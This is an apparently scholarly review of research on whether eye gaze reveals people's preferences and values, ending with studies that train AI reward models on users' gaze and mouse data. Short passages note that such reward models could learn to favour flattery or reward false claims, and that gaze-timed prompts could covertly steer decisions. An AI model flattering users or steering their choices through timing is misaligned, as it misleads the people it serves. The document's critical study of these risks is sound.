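Smith and Krajbich describe the connection between gaze and choice as a stable individual trait. But they tested people in several tasks within a single experiment, so their results don't show that it stays the same from one week to the next. A student who was tired that day, for example, might have been easily swayed by gaze in every task. *The applicability of a cueing paradigm to study individual differences* gives some reason for doubt, because it reports a correlation of only 0.27 between people's scores two weeks apart on a similar measure, how sharply attention falls off with distance. That measure may be noisier than the effect of gaze on choice, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the effect is unstable.

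Even a perfectly stable θ would show only how much a person's gaze affects her choices, so Elena and her neighbour could have the same θ and want completely different things. What people tend to look at is closer to what they value, and there is some evidence that these tendencies last. In *Conceptual priorities shape individual gaze patterns during naturalistic visual attention*, researchers trained models on where people looked in pictures of everyday scenes, then tested the models about a week later on 26 of the same people looking at new pictures. A model trained on a person's own gaze was better at predicting where that person would look than models trained on other people's gaze. But the average accuracy scores were only 0.03 and 0.02, so a person's earlier gaze predicted very little of what they looked at in a new scene.

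## Looking at others' interests in moral choices

Elena's concern for other people is probably a value, unlike her taste in crisps. Researchers can study this concern with much the same equipment by replacing the two snacks with two sums of money, one for the participant and one for a stranger. If gaze reflects what people care about, those who care more about the stranger should look more at the stranger's sum.

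### Dividing money with a stranger

Psychologists call the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes her social value orientation. They measure it by having people choose between ways of dividing money with an anonymous person, and they express the result as an angle. Someone who cares only about her own payoff has an angle of about zero, and generous people have positive angles. Competitive people, who will give up money so that the other person gets less, have negative angles.

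Fiedler, Glöckner and colleagues (2013), in *Social value orientation and information search in social dilemmas*, tracked people's eyes in two experiments. Participants divided money in one and faced public good dilemmas in the other, where each member of a group decides how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. According to the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, in *The cognitive processes involved in decisions in social dilemmas* (2014), people further from pure selfishness took longer to decide, looked more at the others' payoffs, and moved their gaze to and from those payoffs more often.

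The institute measures this as "absolute deviation" from selfishness, which would include competitive people as well as generous ones. *Eye Gaze Patterns of Decision Process in Prosocial Behavior* (Peshkovskaya and Myagkov, 2020) also describes earlier work in which both cooperative and competitive people paid attention to both players' payoffs. This makes sense, because a competitive person has to know the stranger's sum to keep it small. A long look at the stranger's sum may therefore show that it matters to Elena, but not whether she wants it to be high or low. The same problem came up with the teenager who pays attention to his parents' help out of contempt.

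In *Decision Processes in Prosocial vs. Proself Individuals*, Maeda and Hashimoto (2026) tracked the eyes of 123 Japanese students as each made six choices among nine ways of dividing money. By the usual cut-off, 82 students were prosocial and 41 were proself, meaning mainly concerned with their own payoff. Both groups looked longer at their own payoffs than at the other person's, but the prosocial students looked longer at the other person's payoffs than the proself students did, by 0.65 standard deviations. If looking times roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly picked prosocial student would look longer at the other person's payoffs than a randomly picked proself student about 68% of the time.

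But the prosocial students also looked longer at their own payoffs, by 0.45 standard deviations, which suggests that much of the difference comes from looking longer at everything. They divided their attention more evenly, but this effect was small (partial η² = 0.04, p = 0.03). An assistant that treated long looks at other people's payoffs as a sign of concern would partly be measuring how thoroughly someone reads. A student who wants an even split also has to compare two numbers, which takes more looking than finding the largest number in one row.

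Maeda and Hashimoto worked out each student's orientation from the same six choices during which they recorded gaze, so it is hard to say whether gaze adds anything. *Eye tracking social preferences* (2016) raises a similar difficulty. It describes people's concerns once from their choices and once from their eye movements, and reports that the two descriptions broadly agree. This is encouraging, but some agreement is to be expected when both come from the same decisions, because gaze may have influenced the choices or followed them.

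Gaze is ambiguous in another way in Peshkovskaya and Myagkov's own experiment. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Players who cooperated more often looked longer at the part of the screen showing the result of mutual cooperation, five points each. But those five points include the player's own, so players who looked longer may have been hoping to do well themselves. The evidence is also limited because only 14 people wore the eye-tracking glasses.

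How people search for information may also depend on who the other person is. *Prosocial Preferences Condition Decision Effort and Ingroup Biased Generosity in Intergroup Decision-Making* (Rahal, Fiedler and De Dreu, 2020) found that people put different amounts of effort into this search depending on whether the recipient belonged to their own group. A person's gaze while dividing money with a colleague may therefore be a poor guide to their concern for strangers.

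### Predicting generosity from gaze

A harder test is whether gaze improves predictions of someone's generosity when researchers already know many of their choices. Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*. Sixty participants each saw 160 proposals that offered them and an anonymous partner different sums between $0 and $100. They could accept the proposal or refuse it, in which case both people got $50. Every proposal gave one person more than $50 and the other less, so each choice was either generous or selfish. Participants had 1.5 seconds to decide in half of the trials and 10 seconds in the others. The researchers paid out one random trial at a fifth of the stated amounts.

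Participants chose generously in 36.5% of the hurried trials and 41.1% of the unhurried ones, but the difference didn't appear in two follow-up studies. In the first 0.3 seconds of hurried trials, participants as a group looked more at their own sum. They had no significant early bias when they had more time. People who looked more at their own sum early were less generous, especially under time pressure. Early gaze explained about 11% of the variation in generosity, more than time pressure did.

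As with the snacks, gaze may reveal what people care about, affect how they choose, or both. To separate the two, Teoh and colleagues extended the attentional drift-diffusion model so that a person weighs her own sum, her partner's sum and the fairness of the split. A sum affects the decision only after she has looked at it, and it counts for less while she looks at the other sum. The model accounts for where each person looks from moment to moment, so its estimates of the three weights should show what she cares about, separate from the effect of where she looked.

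For 50 participants, the researchers fitted this model to half of the data and used it to predict the other half. They did the same with a version of an earlier model that ignored gaze. The correlation between predicted and actual generosity was 0.91 in the hurried trials and 0.86 in the unhurried ones when the model included gaze, compared with 0.78 and 0.70 when it did not. In the unhurried trials, including gaze therefore raised the share of the differences between people that the model explained from half to about three quarters. The model with gaze also better predicted how each person's generosity changed under time pressure (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.22).

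Gaze helped to predict generosity better than past choices alone, but this was within one task and one session, and the model already had many of the person's choices to learn from. The improvement could also come from the effect of looking on choice, so it doesn't necessarily mean that gaze reveals values.

Other results link gaze more directly to concern for others. Participants with a higher estimated weight on their partner's sum looked less at their own sum early on, and that weight accounted for about 10% of the differences in early gaze. The weight on their own sum was unrelated to early gaze.

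A second study, with 200 people online, doesn't depend on the model. Participants clicked to uncover each sum, and in some trials the researchers chose which sum they uncovered first. People who were more generous in those trials were also more likely to uncover their partner's sum first when they could choose. This is good evidence that attention tracks concern for others, because the participants' own looking habits couldn't have determined what they saw first in the forced trials. The study excluded almost as many people as it kept, though under rules registered in advance.

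The forced trials also changed what people chose. Under time pressure, participants were less generous when they had to uncover their own sum first. With more time, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large and could have been due to chance. A test of Elena's generosity should therefore give her time to answer, because otherwise the order in which she sees the numbers may affect the result.

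Teoh and colleagues mention that early gaze might be partly a habit. In the first study, each person's own sum always appeared in the same place, so selfish participants may have learned to look there automatically, much as Anderson and colleagues' participants learned to notice a colour that had earned them good money.

### Looking at the victim

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2014), in *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations*, had 66 students drive a virtual trolley while wearing a headset with an eye tracker. In most of the trials with people on the tracks, another train blocked the way ahead and one person stood on each of two side tracks. The students had 2.5 seconds to steer left or right. The two people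 differed in gender, skin colour, or whether they faced the trolley.

The 41 students with usable gaze data tended to look slightly longer at the side of the screen showing the person they were about to kill. The ratio of time spent looking at that side to time spent on the other averaged 1.07, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.089). The ratio was 1.21 when the two people differed in gender (p = 0.044), and closer to 1 in the other two conditions. The researchers had expected the students to look away from the person they were about to kill, because an earlier study with pictures had found that people avoid looking at those they have sacrificed.

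This is weak evidence that people look longer at their victims. Only one of the three conditions gave a significant result, and it wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for testing three. Averaging ratios also exaggerates the effect. If one student looks at the victim's side for twice as long as the other side and another student does the reverse, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two students cancel out.

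Even so, the students showed no sign of looking longer at the person they spared. Skulmowski and colleagues suggest that students may have looked at the victim to reassure themselves that their decision was right. They may also have looked where they had already decided to steer (post-decisional gaze). An assistant that treated gaze as a sign of favour would be wrong under either explanation. In 96% of the trials closest to the original problem, the students killed one person to save ten. The group always stood straight ahead in these trials, so the researchers couldn't compare looks to the left and right.

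### Looking at someone who is watching

Cañigueral and Hamilton (2019), in *Being watched*, tested whether looking at another person predicts prosocial choices, those that benefit others. Participants saw two people on video who were presented as charity volunteers. One seemed to be on a live call and the other was openly a recording, but both were recordings. The volunteers read out everyday dilemmas, such as whether to give money to a homeless person, and then asked participants to donate part of a £4 bonus. The researchers analysed data from 32 people, after excluding nine who hadn't believed the cover story and two with poor gaze data.

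How long participants looked at the volunteer during the question didn't predict whether they made a prosocial choice. In the donation task, longer looks went with slightly fewer donations, if anything (p = 0.09). After the everyday dilemmas, but not in the donation task, participants looked at the volunteer for longer when they had given a less prosocial answer. Cañigueral and Hamilton had expected this only on the live call, and suggest that participants were checking for disapproval. But it also happened with the open recording, in which the volunteer couldn't react to their answers.

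These results are compatible with those of Teoh and colleagues, because the volunteer wasn't the person who stood to benefit. In the money-sharing experiments, participants had to look at the partner's sum to find out what was at stake for the partner. People who looked at the volunteer's face learned nothing about the needs of a homeless person. Recording only that someone "looked at the other person" would not distinguish the two cases.

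The study also found that people direct their gaze differently when they think someone is watching them. While the volunteer read out the dilemmas, participants looked at her for 9% of the time when the video was presented as a live call and 15% when it was presented as a recording. They also gave somewhat more prosocial answers on the supposed live call (58% against 53%, p = 0.05). If Elena knows that her assistant follows her eyes, she may change both where she looks and what she answers to appear more respectable, so her gaze and her answers could agree because she is adjusting both for an observer.

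### Choosing when to ask

Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, used gaze to decide when to ask for a choice, whereas other researchers have so far used it to learn about the choice. Participants heard a statement over headphones, such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable", and then saw two answers side by side, such as "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". They believed that the answers would disappear after a random time, when they would have to pick the one they thought morally right. In fact, the computer checked their gaze every hundredth of a second and used it to time the question.

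In the first experiment, the computer asked each of 20 participants for a choice after they had looked at one answer for at least 750 milliseconds and the other for at least 250. They chose the answer they had looked at longer in 59.6% of trials. In the second experiment, with 20 new participants, the computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target before each trial. It used the same minimum times, with the longer one applying to the target, and participants chose the target in 58.2% of trials. In a third experiment, 21 people could also answer before the computer asked. When they waited, they chose the target 55.4% of the time. According to interviews afterwards, none of the participants had noticed that their gaze affected the timing.

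Pärnamets and colleagues argue that, because the computer picked the target at random, only the timing could have caused the departure from 50%. They conclude that gaze "not only reflects a developing moral decision but also influences it".

Even if timing did affect the answers, that wouldn't show that gaze did. Suppose Elena is wavering between two answers and looks at whichever one she currently favours. If the computer interrupts her after a long look at the target, she will often be favouring it at that moment. She will then choose the target more than half of the time, even though looking at it didn't affect her thinking. There is also less reason to expect an effect of looking here than in the snack experiments, because someone who has read "never justifiable" once learns nothing by reading it again.

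### The missing trials

If a participant didn't look at both answers for long enough, the computer prompted them to choose after three seconds anyway. Pärnamets and colleagues excluded these time-outs from their main analysis, which removed 15.8% of trials in the second experiment and 9.9% in the third. *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020) describes Newell and Le Pelley's 2018 objection that this exclusion could produce the result by itself.

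The second experiment's result could occur even if the timing had no effect on participants' choices. We can suppose that their opinions are too firm for timing to influence, and that they look mostly at the answer they agree with. In 100 trials, the random target will be that answer about 50 times, and we can also suppose that they always look at it for long enough. In the other 50 trials, they disagree with the target and may only glance at it, so we can assume that 15 of these trials time out. They then choose the target in 50 of the remaining 85 trials, or 59%. This is almost exactly the result of the second experiment, with almost the same share of time-outs. With the 15 missing trials included, they choose the target in 50 of 100.

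Pärnamets and colleagues also reported that, with the time-outs included, participants chose the target in 53.8% of trials in the second experiment and 53.3% in the third, both still significantly above 50%. Leaving out the time-outs therefore appears to account for only about half of the effect in the second experiment.

Newell and Le Pelley ran their own version and found that the timing affected some judgements about what people saw, but the effect on moral judgements disappeared when they counted the time-outs. They concluded that such a subtle manipulation can't affect moral reasoning.

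### A replication and a simulation

Falandays and Spivey suspected the statements were to blame. Newell and Le Pelley had used the original statements with people from a different culture, who may have had firmer opinions about them. So Falandays and Spivey tested new and reworded statements on students and kept 36 on which between 40% and 60% chose each answer. They then repeated the second experiment with 56 students from the same university, adding 36 yes-or-no questions that they hadn't selected in this way.

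They also simulated the experiment with the attentional drift-diffusion model. They set θ, the weight given to the answer a person isn't looking at, to 0.5, and added a kind of fatigue that makes the eyes drift away from the favoured answer. They ran one simulation with two equally appealing answers and another in which one answer was much more appealing.

| | Students, moral statements | Students, yes-or-no questions | Simulation, equal answers | Simulation, unequal answers |
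|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that timed out | 23.6% | 64.9% | 42.3% | 55.8% |
| Target chosen, without time-outs | 62.7% | 65.7% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| Target chosen, in time-outs only | 20.2% | 40.2% | 27.5% | 34.3% |
| Target chosen, all trials | 52.3% | 49.0% | 57.8% | 55.5% |

Leaving out the time-outs makes the results for the yes-or-no questions misleading. Students chose the target in almost two thirds of the trials they answered in time, but in slightly less than half of all trials.

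For the moral statements, a small effect remained when all trials were counted, but whether it is significant depends on the test. A simple comparison with 50%, one-sided to test only for an effect in the expected direction, gave p = 0.007. A two-sided analysis that allowed for differences between students and between statements gave p = 0.087; a one-sided version would give about 0.04. The evidence for an effect is therefore weaker than the first result suggests, but part of the gap between the two p-values comes from comparing a one-sided test with a two-sided one.

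The model can produce both a real effect of timing and a much larger apparent one when the time-outs are missing. Falandays and Spivey say that the simulation matches the students' results well, but it gets one important comparison wrong. They attribute the lack of an effect on the yes-or-no questions to people already leaning clearly one way. Yet the simulated participants chose the target in 55.5% of trials even when one answer was much more appealing. In a later simulation with a similar model, this figure was 52.0%, which is closer to the students' results. The simulation also isn't evidence that gaze influenced the students' choices, because θ was 0.5 throughout. Timing would probably have some effect even with θ at 1, because gaze in the model tends to follow whichever answer is ahead.

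Pärnamets and Spivey, two of the researchers behind the original experiment, returned to the dispute in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* (Falandays, Spevack and colleagues, 2021). They and their colleagues accept that leaving out trials in which the timing rule never took effect creates a selection problem. They also describe two experiments from 2018 by Ghaffari and Fiedler. The first had the same problem more severely, because participants answered early in 38% of trials and timed out in another 19%.

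The second study avoided this problem and didn't have to leave out any trials. The answers appeared and disappeared in a pattern copied from an earlier participant's gaze, and the target was the answer that participant had chosen. People chose the target 53% of the time for moral statements, but there was no effect for questions about helping others, such as whether they would carry a stranger's shopping. This suggests that controlling what people see can affect some moral answers, though the study didn't test the effect of interrupting them.

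When researchers counted every trial, timing shifted moral answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points, except in Newell and Le Pelley's study, which found no effect. Timing probably has a small effect on questions where people are nearly undecided, but there is little reason to think it can overturn a firm moral belief.

### Influencing the answer being measured

Falandays and colleagues give the example of a woman who has given up veal for moral reasons, though it is her favourite dish. She looks back and forth between the veal and the chicken on a menu, and the waiter happens to arrive while she is looking at the veal. She orders it, but a second or two later she might have ordered the chicken. Anyone who inferred her values from this order would get them wrong.

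An assistant could make the same mistake systematically. Suppose its designers have it ask Elena "Shall I order these?" whenever her gaze settles on a box of eggs, because she seems to have decided by then. If the discount sticker often draws her eye, the assistant will often ask while she is considering the cheap eggs. She may then say yes to them more often than if it had waited, even though nobody intended that effect.

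Others may steer people's decisions on purpose. Pärnamets and colleagues suggest that portable eyewear could monitor shoppers and "carefully time interventions" on them. In Lund University's announcement of the experiment, one researcher says that it is possible to steer a person's decision "in a pre-determined direction". Another says that phones, which can track eye movements, could help people reach decisions.

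Falandays and colleagues also influenced choices without using gaze, by giving participants a computer mouse that moved slightly more easily towards one answer. The effect was small but significant, and it appeared even for questions on which people weren't evenly divided. But a system that follows someone's gaze can adjust its timing to what they are considering at that moment, without changing anything on the screen.

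A three-point shift would rarely change what an assistant learns about Elena alone, but it matters more in a survey of many people's values. A simple random sample of 10,000 people has a margin of error of about one point, so a three-point timing effect on a closely divided question would be larger than the sampling error, and asking more people wouldn't remove it.

Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance when to ask the question, or by letting people answer whenever they are ready. They could also ask again on another day. If Elena's answer depends on when she is asked, she is probably undecided, and the assistant should record that instead of either answer.

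Timing the question by gaze also undermines the evidence that gaze is a valid measure. A system that asks while Elena is looking at one answer will tend to get that answer, and its designers may then conclude that her gaze predicts what she values. To test whether it does, they would need answers from people whose gaze didn't affect when they were asked.

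## Training AI systems on users' gaze and mouse movements

Suppose Elena asks her assistant how hens live on free-range farms. It writes two answers and asks which is better, and her reply becomes a training example for a reward model. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and turns the two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

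If the scores are equal, P(A over B) is 50%, and if A is one point ahead, it is 73%. When Elena picks A, training adjusts the model to reduce −log P(A over B), which raises A's score relative to B's. After thousands of comparisons, developers test the model on new pairs and count how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Comparisons are expensive to collect, and few users volunteer them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied. Some researchers have therefore turned to implicit feedback, which is behaviour, such as gaze, scrolling or viewing time, that gives evidence of what a user likes. In the simplest design, the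 reward model gets each answer and a record of how someone read it.

### Predicted gaze

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) built a reward model of this kind, called GazeReward, using predicted eye movements instead of recording new ones. They took rated answers from two public datasets and ran each answer through two models that predict how people read, both trained on recordings of people reading English texts. One model predicts the total time readers spend on each word. The other also predicts measures such as the length of the first fixation and the number of fixations.

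On the first dataset, OASST1, a reward model based on the language model Llama 3 8B picked the preferred answer 65.5% of the time from text alone and up to 71.5% when predicted gaze was added. On the second, HelpSteer2, accuracy rose from 53.3% to as much as 62.4%. The test sets were small (416 and 364 comparisons), but average accuracy rose with every combination of gaze measures in the main results.

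These gains can't come from what the annotators paid attention to, because the gaze predictions depend only on the text. Elena and her neighbour would get the same predicted gaze for the same answer. Predicted reading times probably help by marking which words are long, rare or difficult, which could be useful to a model that has only about 6,000 comparisons to learn from. The extra inputs and layers might also help for reasons unrelated to reading. Comparing GazeReward with the same model without gaze inputs, as Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did, doesn't separate these explanations. Comparing it with a model given scrambled reading times or plain word lengths would help.

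Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, tried to make the predicted gaze more realistic. People take in some of the text around the point they are looking at. In English, this region reaches only three or four letters to the left but 14 or 15 to the right. So Lee and colleagues spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, with weights proportional to

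exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the word in view, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). σ sets how far attention spreads, and the reward model learns separate values for the left and right. In the most accurate version on OASST1, σ averaged 0.80 for the left and 3.47 for the right. With these values, a token four places to the right gets about half the weight of the token in view, and a token two places to the left gets about 4%.

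Spreading the reading times raised accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8% on OASST1, from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2, and from 65.7% to 74.2% on a third dataset, UltraFeedback. The lower figures are for a model that already used predicted gaze as GazeReward does, not a text-only model.

The improvement may have little to do with the resemblance to human attention. A version that spread the times equally in both directions reached 74.2% on OASST1, and the remaining difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. On HelpSteer2, the model learned to spread attention further to the left, the opposite of how people read English. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading makes the results more stable by smoothing out errors in the predicted times. This smoothing could also explain much of the gain in accuracy.

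### Recorded gaze

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people with a laboratory eye tracker to find out how people read good and bad answers. Each person read two answers to each of 30 questions from OASST1, one answer at a time, and then chose between them. The answers averaged 58 words.

Readers spent longer per word on the rejected answers and fixated on each word more often. Word length can't explain this, because the preferred answers had slightly longer words, which usually take more time to read. But the differences were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. If they roughly follow a bell curve, readers spent longer per word on the rejected answer in about 58% of pairs.

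The analysis classed answers as "rejected" based on the original OASST1 ratings instead of the readers' own choices, and it averaged the gaze of people who had read the same answer. It therefore shows that answers some people disliked took others slightly longer to read, possibly because the answers were badly written. It provides little evidence about whether one reader's gaze reveals that reader's preference.

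Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also ran the answers through one of the two models that had predicted gaze for GazeReward. The predicted reading times for preferred and rejected answers differed by only 0.12 standard deviations, and the predicted numbers of fixations did not differ significantly. Among answers with unanimous annotations, none of the predicted differences was significant, though all the recorded ones were. The predictions missed much of the difference in recorded gaze between preferred and rejected answers, which is another reason to doubt that GazeReward works by imitating human reactions.

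### Fifty-nine workers and their webcams

Chang and colleagues wanted to know what developers could learn from ordinary users with ordinary equipment. Their dataset, IFLLM, comes from 59 online workers who chatted with language models on their own computers. Each worker picked a topic, asked at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds on the task. In one part of the study, two models answered each question side by side and the worker said which answer was better. The website recorded the mouse's position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking about ten times a second.

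This produced 695 paired comparisons. The researchers summarised each recording in measures such as how long the gaze or mouse stayed on each answer and how far into the answer it got. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, to predict the workers' choices from these measures and the lengths of the question and answers. For comparison, they trained language models to predict the choices from the text alone.

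They also tested whether better predictions lead to better AI systems. They used each reward model to label the pairs, then trained eight small language models on the labels by direct preference optimisation. This method makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, without the usual reinforcement learning. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the small models' answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after this training.

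| Source of the labels | Workers' choices predicted correctly | Average improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

Behaviour clearly helped with prediction. Text helped little because all the answers came from capable models and the workers didn't know the topics well, so they rarely had an obvious error to guide their choice. The 64% accuracy may be too high because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measures using all 695 comparisons, including those they later tested on. When they used every measure, accuracy was 61%.

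The language models trained on the version without gaze improved most, even though adding gaze had made the predictions 1.5 percentage points more accurate. That gain in accuracy is about the size of the uncertainty in the estimates. The difference in improvement is somewhat clearer, at roughly twice its standard error. Chang and colleagues suspect that the version with gaze had partly learned noise from the webcam data. The difference in improvement was concentrated in longer answers, where the models improved by 0.23 with gaze and 0.43 without it. For short answers, they improved by about the same amount (0.20 with gaze and 0.22 without).

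It is less clear that users would have noticed the improvement. Two other language models, asked to predict the workers' choices without being trained to do so, were right only 53% and 55% of the time. Language models' judgments of answers therefore seem to have little to do with what these workers preferred, so a higher score from GPT-4.1 mini is weak evidence that the workers would have liked the new answers better. In a small check, people rated one of the eight language models' answers to 30 questions. The answers scored 0.38 points higher after training with gaze and mouse, and no higher after training with text alone. The check didn't include the version without gaze.

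A reward model that needs readers' behaviour as an input can't score a new answer until somebody has read it, whereas an ordinary reward model can score it at once. Chang and colleagues point out that each new round of training would need new readers.

### Length, layout and scrolling

Mouse movements were so informative partly because of the website's design. A long answer didn't fit in its box, so a worker had to move the mouse there and scroll to read the rest. The mouse therefore followed the eyes closely for medium and long answers, but was only weakly related to gaze for short ones, which workers could read without moving it. So the random forest relied much more on gaze when answers were short.

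In this experiment, the position of the mouse largely shows how far someone has read. The further workers got into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect levelled off for those who had read very little or a lot. If the boxes were large enough to show every answer in full, workers would have less reason to move the mouse, and the signal could become much weaker. It could also disappear if people used their phones.

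Layout affected gaze too. Workers read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right. They concentrated on the opening words of the right answer, but looked more at the end of the first line and the beginning of the next few in the left one. When there was only one answer, they finished it early and went back over parts of it. If a reward model is trained on gaze data from one layout, the effects of a different layout could register as a change in what people like.

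Rewarding answers for keeping people reading might also produce answers that save the main point for last. This trial showed no sign of padding, and the language models trained on mouse data without gaze wrote answers about 11% shorter than before. But the models were trained for only one round, on recordings of answers that other models had written, so they could not adapt to how readers responded to their own answers.

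### How accurate is a webcam?

Chang and colleagues estimated gaze with WebGazer, free software that runs in a web browser. It is far less accurate than the laboratory trackers in the snack experiments. Its developers reported an average error of 4.17 degrees, which is more than 12 letters in text of a fairly normal size, according to *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* (Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues, 2026). A laboratory tracker would be off by about 1.4 letters and would usually still identify the right word.

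Recent tests suggest that the error is often larger. In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (Belopolsky and Perdreau, 2026), 101 people used WebGazer on their own computers. The average error was 4.5 centimetres in the first check after calibration and 6.2 centimetres after a few minutes of a game that encouraged them to move their heads. With Chiasm, a tracker made by a company Belopolsky and Perdreau founded, the errors were 2.2 and 3.6 centimetres. They had an interest in this result, but another group found even larger errors with WebGazer. *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking* (Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis, 2026) tested a version from 2016 with 20 people on one laptop. In the standard set-up, the average error was about 7.6 centimetres on a screen 29 centimetres wide.

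An error of four or five centimetres matters less if a researcher only wants to know which half of the screen someone is looking at. *Online eye tracking and real-time sentence processing* describes an early test of WebGazer, after which the researchers advised against using webcams for reading studies, and a later experiment that used WebGazer to reproduce the link between gaze and choice. Chang and colleagues used large text and excluded recordings with poor calibration. They could probably tell which answer a worker was looking at most of the time, but not which line.

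Better software improves webcam eye tracking only up to a point. Serrano-Carot and colleagues recorded 42 people reading text in very large letters, using a newer webcam system and a laboratory tracker at the same time. For sentences that ran over several lines, the positions from the two devices were fairly closely correlated (0.78 horizontally and 0.76 vertically). Both devices also recorded longer looks, on average, at rare words than at common ones. But according to the webcam, readers skipped more than half of the words being studied, compared with about a fifth according to the laboratory tracker. A webcam can therefore show how people read on average but still be wrong about whether a particular person read a particular word.

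WebGazer's gaze estimates also depend on the mouse. *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* explains that the software calibrates itself from mouse clicks, because people usually look where they are pointing. The "gaze" data in IFLLM may therefore already contain some information from the mouse, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Gaze may also have performed poorly more because of the webcams than because of where the workers looked. A better tracker could give a different result, but OASST-ETC used laboratory equipment and still found only small differences, which is a reason not to expect too much.

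### Interest, difficulty and suspicion

Even a perfect recording wouldn't show why someone looked at an answer for a long time. Chang and colleagues found that workers tended to spend more time on the answer they liked. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for pictures. Thirty people each made 60 choices between two AI-generated images while a laboratory tracker recorded their gaze. They looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13 seconds. A simple statistical model using measures like these correctly predicted 68% of choices by people whose data it hadn't learned from.

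As with the snacks, part of this may come from people looking at what they had already chosen. The location of the last fixation alone predicted 76% of choices, and the gaze cascade began about a second before the key press. The 68% figure excludes the location of the last fixation, but it still includes looking times from the final second, when some people had probably already decided.

In OASST-ETC, by contrast, readers spent longer on each word of the rejected answers. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the preferred answers there were longer. Suppose Elena reads a clear answer of 70 words at half a second per word and a confusing one of 50 words at 0.55 seconds per word. She spends 35 seconds on the clear answer and 27.5 on the confusing one. Designers who assume that longer looks mean approval would conclude from total time that she likes the clear answer, but from time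 per word that she likes the confusing one. They would have to know in advance which measure tracks liking, which may depend on the task.

Suspicion is harder to detect. If Elena reads in an answer that "farm fresh" eggs always come from hens that go outdoors, she may reread the sentence twice because she doesn't believe it. Her gaze could look much like that of someone fascinated by it. The workers in IFLLM had little reason to be suspicious, since they knew little about the topics and the answers rarely contained obvious errors. A reward model trained on their behaviour could learn to treat rereading as a good sign, and then reward false claims when experts stop to check them.

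People also read in different ways. Chang and colleagues found that some workers read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and returned to earlier passages, and some hardly read the answer at all. If Elena always reads carefully and her neighbour always skims, ten seconds on an answer may mean boredom for her and unusual interest for him. An assistant could compare each person's reading time with their own average, but it would first need to watch them for a while and probably ask for some ratings. IFLLM isn't well suited to studying these differences, because 27 workers completed 80% of its tasks.

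Some differences between people's gaze data come from the equipment. In Belopolsky and Perdreau's full test of 505 people, Chiasm's average error after the game was 5.0 centimetres for people with glasses and 3.7 for the others. Serrano-Carot and colleagues had to exclude people with glasses from their laboratory comparison. A system that learned from webcam gaze data would serve some users worse than others for reasons unrelated to what they want.

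### Scoring gaze against ratings

All these projects test their predictions against stated preferences. In IFLLM and the image study, these are the participants' own choices between two options. GazeReward and its successor by Lee and colleagues use ratings from existing datasets, and OASST-ETC compares gaze with such ratings. A reward model with a perfect score would reproduce the ratings, including any mistakes and biases. If annotators favour answers that flatter them, a model that learns to favour flattery will score better.

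This way of scoring also couldn't show that gaze was better than ratings, even if it was. Suppose Elena compares two recipes. She says she prefers the first because it is easier to follow, but she looked for a long time at a note in the second about how the hens lived. A reward model that inferred from her gaze that she cares about hens might predict that she would choose the second. The researchers would count this as an error, and training would adjust the model to ignore such looks.

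High accuracy therefore shows that gaze and mouse movements can be an easier way to learn the same preferences. This would be useful because few users rate anything, and the mouse data in IFLLM required no extra effort from users. But it doesn't show that the system has learned anything about the values behind those preferences. Maeda and Hashimoto's study had the same problem, because it compared students' gaze with a measure of generosity based on the same choices.

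The scores from GPT-4.1 mini don't solve this problem. They are independent of the workers' choices, but they reflect what another AI system rates highly, and its makers probably trained it on people's ratings too.

### Confidence and reasons

Gaze may contain information that a rating leaves out. When a user picks one answer over another, the reward model receives only that choice. The user may have been certain or nearly indifferent, and may have chosen the answer for its accuracy, tone or advice.

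Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence that gaze can indicate how confident people are in a choice. After each choice, participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Predictions of whether a choice was confident were right in 66% of trials when based on how many times participants' gaze had switched between the two images, compared with 58% when based on response time alone and 55% for always guessing "not confident". People switched about 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high, so the extra switching wasn't only due to taking longer over hard choices.

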